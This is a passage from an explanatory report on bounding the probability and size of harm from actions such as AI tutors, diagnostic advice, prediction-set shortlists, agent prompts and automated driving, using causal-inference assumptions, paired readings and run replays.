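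The formulas assume that no two outcomes are equal, which is false for test marks and star ratings. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) warns that ties can make one of the standard bounds on the distribution of effects looser than necessary and the other wrong, and gives a corrected version by Zhang and Richardson. For example, the eight students in the first table of this report have scores that are all multiples of ten, and the formula above puts their probability of harm at no more than 62.5%. The true maximum is 50%, which we get by replacing F₁(t) in the upper bound with the share scoring strictly less than t.

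### How much people lose

To bound expected harm, we need to know how large the losses could be as well as how many people lose. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) proves a general result about averages that depend on a person's outcomes under both actions. The paper applies this result to quantities such as the variance of individual effects, but the result also covers the loss max{0, Y(0) − Y(1)}. Expected harm is smallest when people keep the same rank under both actions, so that the best student after a hint is also the best after a solution, and largest when the ranks are reversed.

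The eight students' scores after a hint, from lowest to highest, are 40, 50, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80 and 90. After a solution they are 60, 60, 70, 70, 70, 70, 80 and 80. If we pair the two lists in this order, two students lose 10 points each, so expected harm is 20/8 = 2.5 points. If we reverse one list before pairing, three students lose 10, 20 and 30 points, so expected harm is 60/8 = 7.5 points. Expected benefit is 5 points higher than expected harm in each case. The table also gives the bounds when we pair scores separately for new and experienced students.

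| | All students together | Within contexts, then averaged | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 12.5% to 50% | 12.5% to 37.5% | 25% |
| Expected harm | 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 to 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Expected benefit | 7.5 to 12.5 | 7.5 to 8.75 | 7.5 |

Given only the average effect of 5 points, the harm could be as high as 20. Knowing the full range of scores in each arm lowers that maximum to 7.5, and also knowing who is experienced halves it. A company that keeps only the average score from each arm of its A/B tests loses the information needed to lower the maximum.

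Keeping ranks the same minimises expected harm but not necessarily the number of people harmed. In the example, two students are harmed under this pairing, while only one is harmed under a different pairing, falling from 90 to 70. An analyst who wants both quantities therefore has to bound them separately.

Kawakami and Tian estimate their bounds by pairing each person in the default arm with the score at the same or opposite rank in the other arm, then averaging the quantity of interest over these artificial pairs. In their simulations, this works reasonably well with 100 people and is stable with 1,000. Estimation becomes harder when the analyst conditions on many characteristics at once, a problem they leave open.

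### Newer estimators and the width of the bounds

Yan and colleagues do condition on many characteristics, but they estimate the probability of harm, not its size. They correct for errors in their models much as Kallus does. They ran the simulation described earlier 300 times, with 5,000 people each time. The true value of total harm was 22%, and the exact bounds on it were about 8% and 33%. In one setting, the plug-in method's ranges, which allow for sampling error, covered both exact bounds in only 7% of the datasets. The plug-in method put the lower bound at about 10% on average, so it tended to overstate the proven harm. The corrected method's ranges covered both bounds in every dataset. They are probably wider than necessary, because such ranges are meant to cover both bounds only about 95% of the time.

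An earlier method, from *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (Melnychuk, Feuerriegel and van der Schaar, 2024), estimates the bounds for each kind of person instead of averaging over the population. It trains one neural network to predict the full range of outcomes under each action, then a second to predict the bounds, with a correction for errors in the first. For one case in a partly simulated dataset, the average effect among similar people is about 2.3, and the exact bounds on the chance that the treatment fails to help are 0 and 24%.

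On a test with 785 characteristics, the method's typical error for the upper bound was 0.347, compared with 0.399 for the plug-in method. But the results varied between runs by more than that difference, and Melnychuk and colleagues note that simpler methods sometimes do as well or better on small samples. Bounds for an individual user, rather than a whole population, should therefore be treated with caution unless there is a lot of data.

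Even a good estimator can't narrow the exact bounds. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports a field experiment on repayment terms. After accounting for the branch and the day of the week, it finds that between 28% and 96% of borrowers benefit on one of its measures. That is strong evidence that the terms help at least a sizeable minority. But the share who don't benefit could be anywhere from 4% to 72%, so an official worried about harm would learn very little.

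Sometimes the question is whether people who had a bad outcome would have avoided it without the action. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on the probability that someone who passed one threshold under the action would have stayed below another without it. In a hypothetical randomised trial, 10% of a chatbot's users score 20 or more on a distress scale after a month, compared with 8% of people without the chatbot. At least 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 20% of the users who reach 20 would have stayed below 20 without the chatbot.

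The analyst can also estimate how many of these users the chatbot harmed by more than a set amount. If 9% of people without the chatbot score 15 or more, at least 1 − 0.09/0.10 = 10% of the users who reached 20 would otherwise have scored below 15, so the chatbot made them more than 5 points worse off. The upper bound is 100% with or without this minimum loss, because 91% of people without the chatbot score below 15, while only 10% of users reached 20. The trial therefore proves that the chatbot caused some of the severe distress among its users, but it can't rule out that the chatbot caused all of it.

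## Assumptions that narrow the estimate

To get a narrower range or a single figure, an analyst has to assume something about how each person's two outcomes are related. Different assumptions give very different answers from the same data. The table applies four of them to the invented drug trial, in which 49% of patients recover with the drug and 21% recover without it.

| Assumption | Probability of harm | Probability of benefit |
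|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.21 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Monotonicity | 0 | 0.28 |
| Independence of the two outcomes | 0.107 | 0.387 |
| Preserved ranking | 0 | 0.28 |
| A full causal model | One figure from 0 to 0.21, depending on the equations | Harm plus 0.28 |

The trial's results fit every row equally well, so the reasons for choosing one must come from outside the trial. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, object that most existing estimates of harm rest on untestable or ambiguous assumptions. They give only bounds, which they narrow by sorting a trial's participants into groups.

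### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that the action makes nobody worse off than the default would. Harm is then zero and benefit equals the average effect. This is useful for estimating how many people the drug saved, but not for finding out whether it harmed anyone, because the assumption sets harm to zero whatever the drug did.

Data can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. In the earlier tutor example, the fall in experienced students' pass rate rules it out. A rise in every context would not have proved it, because a pass rate can rise even if the tutor causes some students to fail who would otherwise have passed.

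The assumption is plausible for software that checks mammograms after a radiologist has finished and can only add women to the list for further tests. Such software can't turn a detected cancer into a missed one, unless radiologists take less care because they know the software will check after them. The assumption is much less plausible when radiologists see the advice while they are deciding, as in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, because wrong advice can lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

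### Independence within a context

Suppose instead that, among people in the same context, those who would succeed under the default are no more likely than anyone else to succeed under the action. We can then multiply the two rates:

probability of harm in context x = p₀(x) × (1 − p₁(x))

Here p₀(x) is the success rate under the default and p₁(x) is the rate under the action. For the drug trial, this gives 0.21 × 0.51 = 0.107.

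The estimate depends on which contexts the analyst records. In the tutor example, 10% of new students pass after a hint and 60% after a solution, so the formula gives 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% harmed. For experienced students it gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%, and the average is 15.5%. Applied to the overall pass rates of 50% and 65%, the same formula gives 17.5%. The two figures can't both be right, so recording one more characteristic can refute independence at the coarser level, but a trial can't refute it within the finest contexts recorded.

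Independence is usually a poor assumption about people, because lasting traits such as health or ability affect both outcomes. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) discusses a trial of the sepsis drug Xigris, in which 31% of the control group died within 28 days and the drug cut this by 6 percentage points. If patients' outcomes with and without the drug were independent, the drug would have killed 0.69 × 0.25 = 17% of patients and saved 23%. It would then have decided whether 40% of patients lived or died, which is hard to believe when survival depends so much on how ill they were to begin with.

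In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, an unrecorded trait strongly affects both outcomes. The true probability of harm is 7.75%, but assuming independence within contexts gives 16.0%. They therefore replace independence with a correlation, ρ, between a person's two outcomes:

probability of harm = p₀(1 − p₁) − ρ × √{p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁)}

Setting ρ to zero gives the independence formula. If the analyst assumes only that ρ isn't negative, the independence figure becomes an upper bound. In the drug trial, this assumption nearly halves the maximum, from 0.21 to 0.107. It means that people who would do well in one arm of the trial would also tend to do well in the other.

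An upper limit on ρ can show that an action harms some people even though it helps on average, because harm is then zero only if ρ takes the highest value that the two success rates allow. That value is 0.53 for the drug trial, 0.86 for Xigris, and 0.995 when the odds of success are only 1% higher under the action. A small average improvement, which many A/B tests find, is therefore compatible with zero harm only if almost everyone would have had the same outcome either way. Wu and colleagues think that experienced practitioners can often give a rough range for ρ. Its sign is easier to defend than its size, because nobody observes both outcomes in one person.

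Independence is most plausible when the outcomes come from separate random draws. If a language model attempts the same programming task under two different prompts, luck on one attempt doesn't affect luck on the other. Independence is implausible for students taking a test, because a strong student will probably pass with either kind of help.

### Preserved ranking

For graded outcomes, economists often assume that people keep the same rank under both actions, which they call rank invariance. If Q₀(u) is the score at rank u under the default and Q₁(u) is the score at that rank under the action, then

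expected harm = average over all ranks u of max{0, Q₀(u) − Q₁(u)}

For the eight students in the first table, this is the lower bound of 2.5 points, which happens to be the true value. If the outcome can take only two values and the success rate is higher under the action, the assumption, like monotonicity, implies that nobody is harmed.

*Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026), which is about cut-off scores for programmes, suggests that the assumption is a fair approximation when scores mostly reflect lasting differences between people and random shocks are small. The assumption may also be more plausible among people with the same recorded characteristics.

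Refuting preserved ranking takes recorded characteristics as well as the scores from a trial, since any two lists of scores can be matched from top to bottom. For example, if dyslexic students make up 5% of the top half after a hint and 15% after a solution, some of them must have overtaken other students.

The assumption that the ranking is preserved is reasonable for a tool that fills in repetitive parts of a form, because fast workers will probably still finish first. It fails in the earlier model of stubborn students, where the ranking reverses completely.

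*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) relaxes the assumption by letting ranks change in any way for a share t of people, while most people's ranks stay the same. It assumes that both groups have the same distribution of outcomes under each action. The paper uses this to bound the share of people who benefit, and the same reasoning works for expected harm. For the eight students, setting t to 20% lowers the upper bound on expected harm from 7.5 points to 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 3.5 points.

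### A full causal model

With a complete set of equations, an analyst can compute harm exactly. Richens and colleagues do this for the drug aripiprazole, using a model that other researchers fitted to randomised trials:

improvement in symptoms = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

Here a is the daily dose and f is a smooth curve. The θs vary randomly around their estimated values, and ε is noise. The default is a dose of zero. Because ε is the same at every dose, it cancels when we compare a dose with the default, so all the harm comes from variation in the θs. If the effect of a dose is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, then

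expected harm = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left.

The estimate depends heavily on how the noise is treated. In the earlier example from Richens and colleagues, Alice's AI assistant makes a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does, so the expected harm is zero. This assumes that the market would have moved the same way without the trade. If the market's movements were instead drawn independently for each action, with the same standard deviation of $100, the difference between Alice's two returns would still average $10, but its standard deviation would be $141. By the formula, expected harm would then be about $52 and expected benefit about $62.

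Both versions give the same distribution of returns under each action, so no experiment could distinguish them. Data can refute a causal model that predicts the wrong average or spread, but not one that is wrong only about how the noise carries over from one action to the other. Alice's model is plausible because a small investor's trade doesn't move the market. A model of how a chatbot affects loneliness would be much harder to defend, since nobody knows the equations.

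### When outcomes are partly random

Noise in a causal model usually stands for unrecorded causes. But an outcome might be partly random even given everything about the person and the situation, and then there is no definite fact about what would have happened under the other action.

Peet and Pitcovski argue that very unlikely possibilities cause serious trouble for the counterfactual definition of harm. Suppose a woman dies at 20. She would almost certainly have had a good life, but there was a tiny chance that a quantum fluctuation would have damaged her brain and left her in constant pain. On the standard view of counterfactuals, that possibility counts along with all the others, so it is indeterminate whether her death harmed her. Ignoring freak events avoids this problem, but Peet and Pitcovski show that it creates another when the freak event actually happens, because missing out on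 a real benefit can then count as a benefit.

Another way to deal with the possibilities is to assign them probabilities, and Beckers (2025) gives a general account of this kind in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*. Pearl assumes that hidden variables could always turn a probabilistic model into a deterministic one. The statistician Philip Dawid rejects this assumption as metaphysics and concludes that we should do without counterfactuals. Beckers agrees that the hidden variables may not exist but keeps the counterfactuals. If a model already includes every cause, any remaining variation is pure chance, so the outcomes under two different actions are independent once all the causes are fixed. Beckers notes that others have suggested the same rule, including Dawid and, in an example about Russian roulette, Gelman and Mikhaeil.

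Suppose a coding assistant fixes a particular bug in 60% of attempts with its old prompt and 80% with a new one. If it has just succeeded with the new prompt, then on Beckers's account the probability that it would have failed with the old one is exactly 40%. Before the attempt, the probability of harm from using the new prompt is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability of benefit is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

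The new prompt counts as harmful in this sense even though it raises the chance of success. Watson and Beckers point out that this happens in almost every case where outcomes are random. The probability of harm is the chance of success under the default times the chance of failure under the action. It is zero only if the default is certain to fail or the action is certain to succeed.

In a deterministic model, the probability of harm is the share of people whom the action would make worse off. With random outcomes, it is the probability that the action leads to a bad result and the default would have led to a good one. Under this definition, even an action that changes nobody's chances can have a positive probability of harm. If a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with either of two identical pills, swapping one for the other harms her with probability 0.25 and benefits her with probability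 0.25. Few people would call this harm in the ordinary sense. Watson and Beckers suggest using the figure for an ineffective treatment as a reference point when deciding how much weight to give harm.

Beckers's account gives exact answers only if the causal model includes every cause. Beckers says this is hard in general but realistic for systems we build, including AI systems. The account may therefore work for estimating whether a language model answers correctly, but it is unlikely to work for estimating how the answer affects the user, whose health, mood and history are mostly unrecorded.

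### Weaker assumptions for random outcomes

Watson and Beckers work out what can be learned when outcomes are partly random and some causes are hidden. They combine trial results with records of what people chose for themselves, and study three assumptions weaker than the ones above.

**Stochastic monotonicity** means that the action never lowers anyone's chance of success, although it may still turn out worse on a particular occasion. If outcomes are random, ordinary monotonicity is far more demanding, because it requires every person to be either certain to succeed under the action or certain to fail under the default. Stochastic monotonicity is plausible when a language model is given a calculator to check its arithmetic, but not when an AI tutor gives worked solutions to students who would learn more from a hint.

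The test requires the success rate when people choose for themselves to be at least the rate when everyone gets the default and at most the rate when everyone gets the action. This is the same as requiring that the action doesn't lower the average outcome in either group, those who would choose it or those who would avoid it. Ordinary monotonicity has the same test, so passing it doesn't distinguish between the two assumptions.

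Watson and Beckers apply the assumption to the drug trial, where their invented records of patients' choices have already lowered the upper bound on harm from 0.21 to 0.16. In those records, 42% of patients recover when they choose for themselves, which lies between 21% and 49%, so the data pass the test. In a group with recovery rates p₁ with the drug and p₀ without it, stochastic monotonicity limits harm to

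p₀(1 − p₁) / (p₀ + 1 − p₁)

The 70% of patients who choose the drug have recovery rates of 40% with it and 10% without it, so their limit is 0.06/0.70 = 0.086. The 30% who avoid it have rates of 70% and 47%, so their limit is 0.183. The weighted average of the two limits is 0.7 × 0.086 + 0.3 × 0.183 = 0.115. If the analyst assumes ordinary monotonicity instead, the limit falls to zero.

The fall from 0.16 to 0.115 settles whether a doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit should give the drug. But in the worst case that Watson and Beckers construct, the whole 0.115 is the same kind of bad luck as in the example of the identical pills. The drug guarantees recovery for some patients who would certainly have died without it, and all the harm occurs among the other patients, whose chances it doesn't change.

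**The margin condition** requires that each person's probability of taking the action, and of success under each action, not be too close to 0 or 100%. This narrows the bounds because their extreme values usually require some people's outcomes to be certain. Suppose every patient in the drug trial has between a 5% and a 95% chance of recovery, with or without the drug. With only the trial data, harm must then lie between about 0.034 and 0.178, instead of between 0 and 0.21.

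To test a margin, the analyst checks whether any mixture of people who satisfy it could produce the observed rates. In the drug example, only 10% of those who choose the drug would recover without it, so the data rule out a margin above 10 percentage points for recovery without the drug. A small margin is plausible for a language model that samples its answers at random on hard problems. But the same model may get an easy question right 999 times in 1,000, which would make a margin of 5 points false.

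**Limited confounding** is the assumption that hidden causes can shift a person's probability of taking the action only so far from the overall rate. A tight limit might hold for an app that assigns help almost at random, but probably not for one that lets panicking students ask for the full solution.

The data can show that a limit is too tight. In the drug example, 21 of every 100 patients would recover without the drug, and only 7 of those 21 (33%) choose it, compared with 70% of all patients. Hidden causes must therefore shift some people's probability of choosing the drug by at least 37 percentage points, so any limit below 37 points contradicts the data.

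### Tests with known answers

Watson and Beckers test the margin condition and limited confounding on populations they built from real data, so they know the right answers. For the first population, they use 48,842 records from Adult, a standard income dataset, to study how a bachelor's degree affects the chance of earning more than $50,000. They fit a model in which being over or under 45 affects both education and income, then hide age from the analysis.

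Without any assumption, the range for the probability of benefit is 0.161 wide. Assuming the true margin of 0.122 narrows it to 0.030. The range for the probability of harm shrinks by the same amount, because the difference between the two probabilities is known. However, Watson and Beckers call the margin optimistic. Real people differ in many ways besides being over or under 45, and a more detailed model would put some of their chances closer to 0 or 100%.

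The second population comes from JOBS II, a randomised trial of a job-search programme for unemployed workers in Michigan. The outcome is whether a participant has more or fewer symptoms of depression than the median, and the hidden cause is depression at the start. The true limit on confounding is 0.0125, and using it makes the ranges about 40% narrower. Such a tight limit is realistic here because offers of the programme were assigned at random, but it would rarely be justified for logs of ordinary use.

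Watson and Beckers also built 18 artificial populations, nine for each assumption. The range for the probability of benefit typically narrowed by 44% with the true margin and by 28% with the true limit on confounding. The reduction varied from about 16% to 68%, and every range contained the true value.

That last result requires the true limits, which a real analyst wouldn't know. The tests show only whether some possible population fits the assumption, not whether the real one does. In the Adult data, margins up to about 0.159 pass the tests, although the true margin is 0.122. In the drug trial, a 5-point margin on patients' chances of recovery passes even if the drug harms nobody, and the analyst would then wrongly report that harm is at least 0.034.

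### Reporting harm over a range of assumptions

For this reason, Watson and Beckers recommend reporting how the bounds change as the limits change. *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (2023) does something similar, plotting bounds on both probabilities against assumed limits on hidden confounding. For the drug trial, an analyst could vary the correlation between a patient's two outcomes:

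| Correlation | Probability of harm | Probability of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| −0.51 (lowest possible) | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.53 (highest possible) | 0 | 0.28 |

Masten and Poirier work in the opposite direction, starting with a conclusion and finding the weakest assumptions under which it holds. Suppose a regulator will accept a drug that harms at most 10% of patients. By the formula, the drug meets that limit only if the correlation is at least 0.035. If the limit is 5%, the correlation must be at least 0.28. The regulator can then argue about whether that correlation is believable, instead of about a harm figure whose assumption is unstated.

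The same method works for two assumptions at once. Masten and Poirier study how being a child soldier in Uganda affected later wages, allowing both for changes in wage rank and for hidden causes of who became a soldier. The weakest assumptions that still support a conclusion form a curve, because relaxing one means tightening the other. Modest conclusions still held when both assumptions failed somewhat. Some stronger ones held up fairly well when wage ranks could change, but not necessarily when there could be hidden causes.

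For the AI tutor, the company should first report that solutions raise the pass rate by 15 points and harm between 10% and 20% of students, since these findings require no assumption about how the two outcomes are related. It can add that harm is at most 15.5% if, among new students and among experienced ones, those who would pass after a hint are at least as likely as the others to pass after a solution. It can't assume monotonicity, because its own data rule it out. To claim the minimum of 10%, it would have to assume that solutions harm no new students and benefit no experienced ones. As with the default action, it should choose the range of assumptions before seeing the results.

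## Observing or reconstructing both outcomes for the same case

An analyst needs fewer of these assumptions if both actions can be tried on the same case. A radiologist can read the same scan twice, once alone and once with an AI system's advice, but a student who has seen a worked solution can't unlearn it. If reading alone is the default action, the advice causes harm in cases where the radiologist is right alone and wrong with the advice.

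### The same expert with and without AI

*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* compares radiologists' diagnoses with and without the language model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the results for 500 cases.

| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 362 | 24 | 386 |
| Wrong alone | 104 | 10 | 114 |
| Total | 466 | 34 | 500 |

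The probability of harm is 24/500 = 4.8% and the probability of benefit is 104/500 = 20.8%. The difference, 16 points, is the rise in accuracy from 77.2% to 93.2%. If one group of radiologists had worked alone and another with the AI, we would know only the totals, and harm could be anything from 0 to 6.8%. (The counts appear to be averages over junior and senior radiologists, whose diagnoses changed in 150 and 106 of the 500 cases.)

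Many studies of this kind collect both readings of each case but publish only the totals. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, readers with AI advice caught 154 of 170 strokes, up from 127 without it, and correctly cleared 67 of 80 stroke-free cases, down from 71. The advice must therefore have turned at least 4 correct readings into wrong ones, but from the totals alone the number could be as high as 29.

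A reader can sometimes use a p-value to work out how many cases advice improved and how many it spoiled. *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* tested three surgeons on 50 X-rays each and compared their accuracy with and without AI advice using McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where one reading was right and the other wrong. One junior surgeon's accuracy rose from 72% to 86%, a net gain of 7 cases, with a p-value of 0.039. The exact test gives 0.016 for 7 cases gained and none lost, 0.039 for 8 gained and 1 lost, and 0.065 for 9 gained and 2 lost, so the advice spoiled one of this surgeon's correct readings. The same method gives 6 gained and 1 lost for the other junior surgeon, but the senior surgeon's p-value of 1 fits several pairs of counts.

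### Memory, order and inconsistency

The two readings only approximate the two potential outcomes, because they happen at different times. If radiologists remember a scan and repeat their first answer, the estimates of harm and benefit will both be too low. Researchers therefore usually leave a gap between readings, such as the six weeks in the mammogram study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues.

Improvement from practice can also be mistaken for an effect of the AI. The radiologists in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* worked alone in the first round and with AI in the second. Their agreement with one another rose from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement, but some of the increase could come from having done the task before.

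The standard remedy is to have half the readers use the AI first. This corrects the estimate of the net effect but not the estimate of harm. Suppose the AI is useless, and practice alone makes readers right on an extra 10% of cases in the second round. Readers who use the AI second seem to gain 10% from it, while those who use it first seem to lose 10%. Averaged over both groups, the estimated net effect is correctly zero, but the table shows 5% harm and 5% benefit.

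Readers also sometimes judge the same case differently on a second reading. If a radiologist has an independent 90% chance of being right on each reading, about 9% of cases will go from right to wrong by chance and another 9% from wrong to right, and useless advice will appear to have caused these changes. A study can measure this inconsistency by asking some readers to judge the same cases twice without AI. If 4% of cases go from right to wrong without advice, a figure of 4.8% with advice is weak evidence that the advice misled anyone. Subtracting 4% from 4.8% wouldn't give the true harm, because good advice also prevents some random errors.

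In another design, each radiologist gives an answer, sees the advice immediately and then decides whether to change the answer. This removes most of the inconsistency. But the study then measures the effect of showing advice after a first answer, which may differ from the effect of showing it from the start, because people who have already committed to an answer may follow advice less readily.

### Estimating harm from unaided answers

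Analysts can estimate the harm from one kind of system before anybody uses it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, by Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, studies the shortlist systems mentioned earlier, which require an expert to choose one of the listed answers. A classifier scores every possible answer. The shortlist contains the highest-scoring answer and any others that reach a cut-off, so a lower cut-off gives a longer list.

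Suppose someone has to identify the animal in a blurry photo of a bear, choosing from a shortlist provided by an AI system. The shortlist may help her if it leaves out dogs and she would have said "dog" without it, but it forces her to make a mistake if it leaves out bears and she would have said "bear". Richens and colleagues start from what happened with a system and ask what would have happened without it. Straitouri and colleagues start from the unaided answer and ask what would have happened with the shortlist. Averaged over everyone, the two approaches give the same expected harm, but the second doesn't require exposing anyone to the system.

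Unaided answers and the classifier's scores show how often the shortlist would exclude an answer that the expert would have got right. They don't show whether a shortlist that includes the right answer could still lead someone astray. An assumption called counterfactual monotonicity, which *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) also uses, rules this out. It states that anyone who would choose the right answer from a longer list would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it. Then

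probability of harm = share of cases where the expert is right alone and the right answer is not on the shortlist

No experiment can verify the assumption, because it compares two answers the same person would give in the same state of mind. It could fail if the shortlist made her less sure, for example by offering only "bear" and "dog" when she hadn't considered a dog.

A weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, requires that for each image, the share of people who answer correctly be at least as high with the shorter list, as long as that list contains the right answer. Experiments can check this assumption, but it gives only bounds. The table shows an invented example with 100 cases.

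| | Right answer on the shortlist | Right answer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right alone | 74 | 3 |
| Expert wrong alone | 18 | 5 |

Under counterfactual monotonicity, the shortlist harms 3% of cases. Under the weaker assumption, experts make at most 18 mistakes when the right answer is on the list, since they would make 18 alone. But the mistakes they make with the list could all be in cases they would have got right alone, so harm is between 3% and 21%. Straitouri and colleagues found that this range is often wide. Analysts could narrow it when several people judge each image. If only 10% of people recognise an image unaided, a shortlist can't harm more than 10% of them on that image, but the formula would allow up to 90%.

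### Capping harm with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a setting that keeps an average loss below a chosen limit. Here the loss is harm and the setting is the cut-off:

1. Collect unaided answers to n cases for which the right answers are known.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the cases in which the expert was right and the shortlist would have left out the right answer.
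3. Add 1 to the count and divide by n + 1.
4. Keep the cut-offs for which the result is no more than the limit.

With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, a cut-off passes if using it would have harmed at most 9 of them. The test adds 1 to the number harmed, as if the system will harm the next case, because the sample may by chance contain fewer harms than expected.

The limit applies to the average over possible samples and new cases, so the system could stay under 1% overall while harming some group of people far more often. It also holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. Under the weaker assumption, Straitouri and colleagues cap the two parts of the upper bound separately. Longer shortlists shrink the first part but increase the second. In the example above, the second part alone is 18%, so that cut-off couldn't meet a limit of 5%.

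They tested the method on photographs distorted with noise. The first dataset, ImageNet16H, contains 32,431 answers from 145 people who chose from 16 categories without help. None of them used a shortlist, so a statistical model had to predict how accurate people would be with one. The second dataset contains 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who did use shortlists.

In the first dataset, with all five classifiers, every cut-off that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so meeting the limit meant lower accuracy. The second dataset showed the same trade-off, although people's actual accuracy differed somewhat from the model's predictions. The evidence about accuracy is good because people used the shortlists. The harm figures in both datasets come from the formula and depend on the unverifiable assumption.

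### Repeating a software run from the same state

A person repeating a task remembers the first attempt, but an engineer can return a computer program, including its memory, to an earlier state. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator that can save a complete scene, including how long objects have been touching, and restore it in two copies. The experimenter changes something in one copy and compares the two outcomes.

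Researchers do the same with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *ReplayRCA* (2026) repeats an agent's recorded actions and checks that every response from the environment matches the record exactly. It then replaces one action and lets the agent continue.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so even after restoring the environment, we still have to decide how to handle chance. Suppose an agent's success depends on two coin flips. The default action succeeds if the first coin lands heads (50% of the time), and a new action succeeds if at least one coin lands heads (75% of the time). We can compare the two actions using the same flips, or flip both coins again for the second run. In the last row of the table, the new action instead succeeds if at least one coin lands tails, which also happens 75% of the time.

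| How the runs are paired | Probability of harm | Probability of benefit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same flips | 0 | 25% | +25 points |
| Fresh flips | 12.5% | 37.5% | +25 points |
| Same flips, new action needs a tail | 25% | 50% | +25 points |

With the same flips, the new action succeeds whenever the default does, so it never does harm. With fresh flips, the default succeeds and the new action fails in 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% of pairs. In the last row, two heads make the default succeed and the new action fail. The success rates are the same throughout, so we can't determine from the rates alone which harm figure to report.

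It makes sense to share any randomness that the agent's action doesn't affect, such as which customer calls next. For the agent's own choice of words, the effect of sharing randomness depends on how the software turns random numbers into text. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares language models that share random numbers. Two identical copies of a model then always give the same answer, so switching between them does no harm. If each copy draws its own random numbers, the switch seems to harm some users and benefit others, as in the earlier example of the identical pills.

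The method needs a rule for how a model's choice of word changes when its probabilities change. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a rule that keeps the original word if the new situation raises its odds relative to the alternatives. A widely used sampling program works this way. But another program could produce each text with the same probability as this one and pair the outcomes differently, as in the last row of the table.

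Sharing random numbers between two models doesn't change the average difference between their scores. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to estimate that difference on three standard benchmarks when both models used the same random draws. Sharing did change how often one model's answer beat another's in head-to-head comparisons, because a win rate, like harm, depends on how outcomes are paired. They prove that this can change the ranking of three or more models.

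Experimenters often can't control the random numbers. *RippleCP* (2026), which runs coding agents from the same saved point with and without an extra checkpoint, reports that the difference between the two runs can change sign when they are repeated. It therefore repeats the runs and averages the results. ReplayRCA continues the run five times after the replacement action and five times after the original one. If the agent succeeds four times with the replacement and once with the original, the estimated effect is 60 percentage points.

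Repeated runs give a success rate for each action from exactly the same state, so the analyst can compute the earlier bounds on harm using the whole state as the context. But five runs of each action are too few. If both actions succeed half the time, the default will often do better by luck. Counting every gain as zero then gives an average loss of about 12 percentage points, even though the actions are equally good.

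A replay can also go wrong if it doesn't restore everything. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) notes that a saved state has to include hidden details such as a tool's internal counters and which search index it was using. RippleCP restores files and the agent's transcript but not running processes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reviews such methods and finds that some have no reported measure of how faithful their replays are. A basic check is to replay the original action and see whether it produces the original results.

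### Replaying fatal road crashes

Replays become less certain when they include the physical world. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) notes that a model of an AI agent's physical surroundings is only an approximation, whereas a model of the agent itself can describe how it really chooses its actions. Companies that make self-driving vehicles still rely on such replays, because deaths are so rare that it would take a long time to learn from road data how many a new system would prevent. Aurora's *Preventing fatal collisions* describes simulations of 14 fatal crashes on a Californian motorway in which the company's automated driver replaced the people involved.

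Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results. The researchers excluded crashes that didn't suit the software, such as those on faster roads, which left 72. They then replaced one of the vehicles in each crash with a simulated Waymo car.

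Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compare the Waymo car with a model of a sober human driver who is already looking at the danger. The comparison covers the 16 simulations in which the car had to brake or swerve urgently because of someone else's unexpected move.

| | Crashes avoided | Reduction in serious-injury risk |
|---|---|---|
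| Waymo car | 12 of 16 | 93% |
| Modelled attentive driver | 10 of 16 | 84% |

The reductions are relative to the original crashes. With the attentive driver as the default, the Waymo car's measured harm is zero, because its injury risk was no higher than the driver's in any of the 16 cases. Its benefit is a reduction in risk equal to 9% of the original total.

However, the replays can show lives saved but almost never lives lost, because every case was a fatal crash with a human driving, and the automated car can hardly do worse than the original drivers. To find harm, researchers would also have to replay journeys that people completed safely and check whether the automated car would have crashed. Comparing the car with the attentive driver helps somewhat, because that driver could have avoided a crash that the car didn't.

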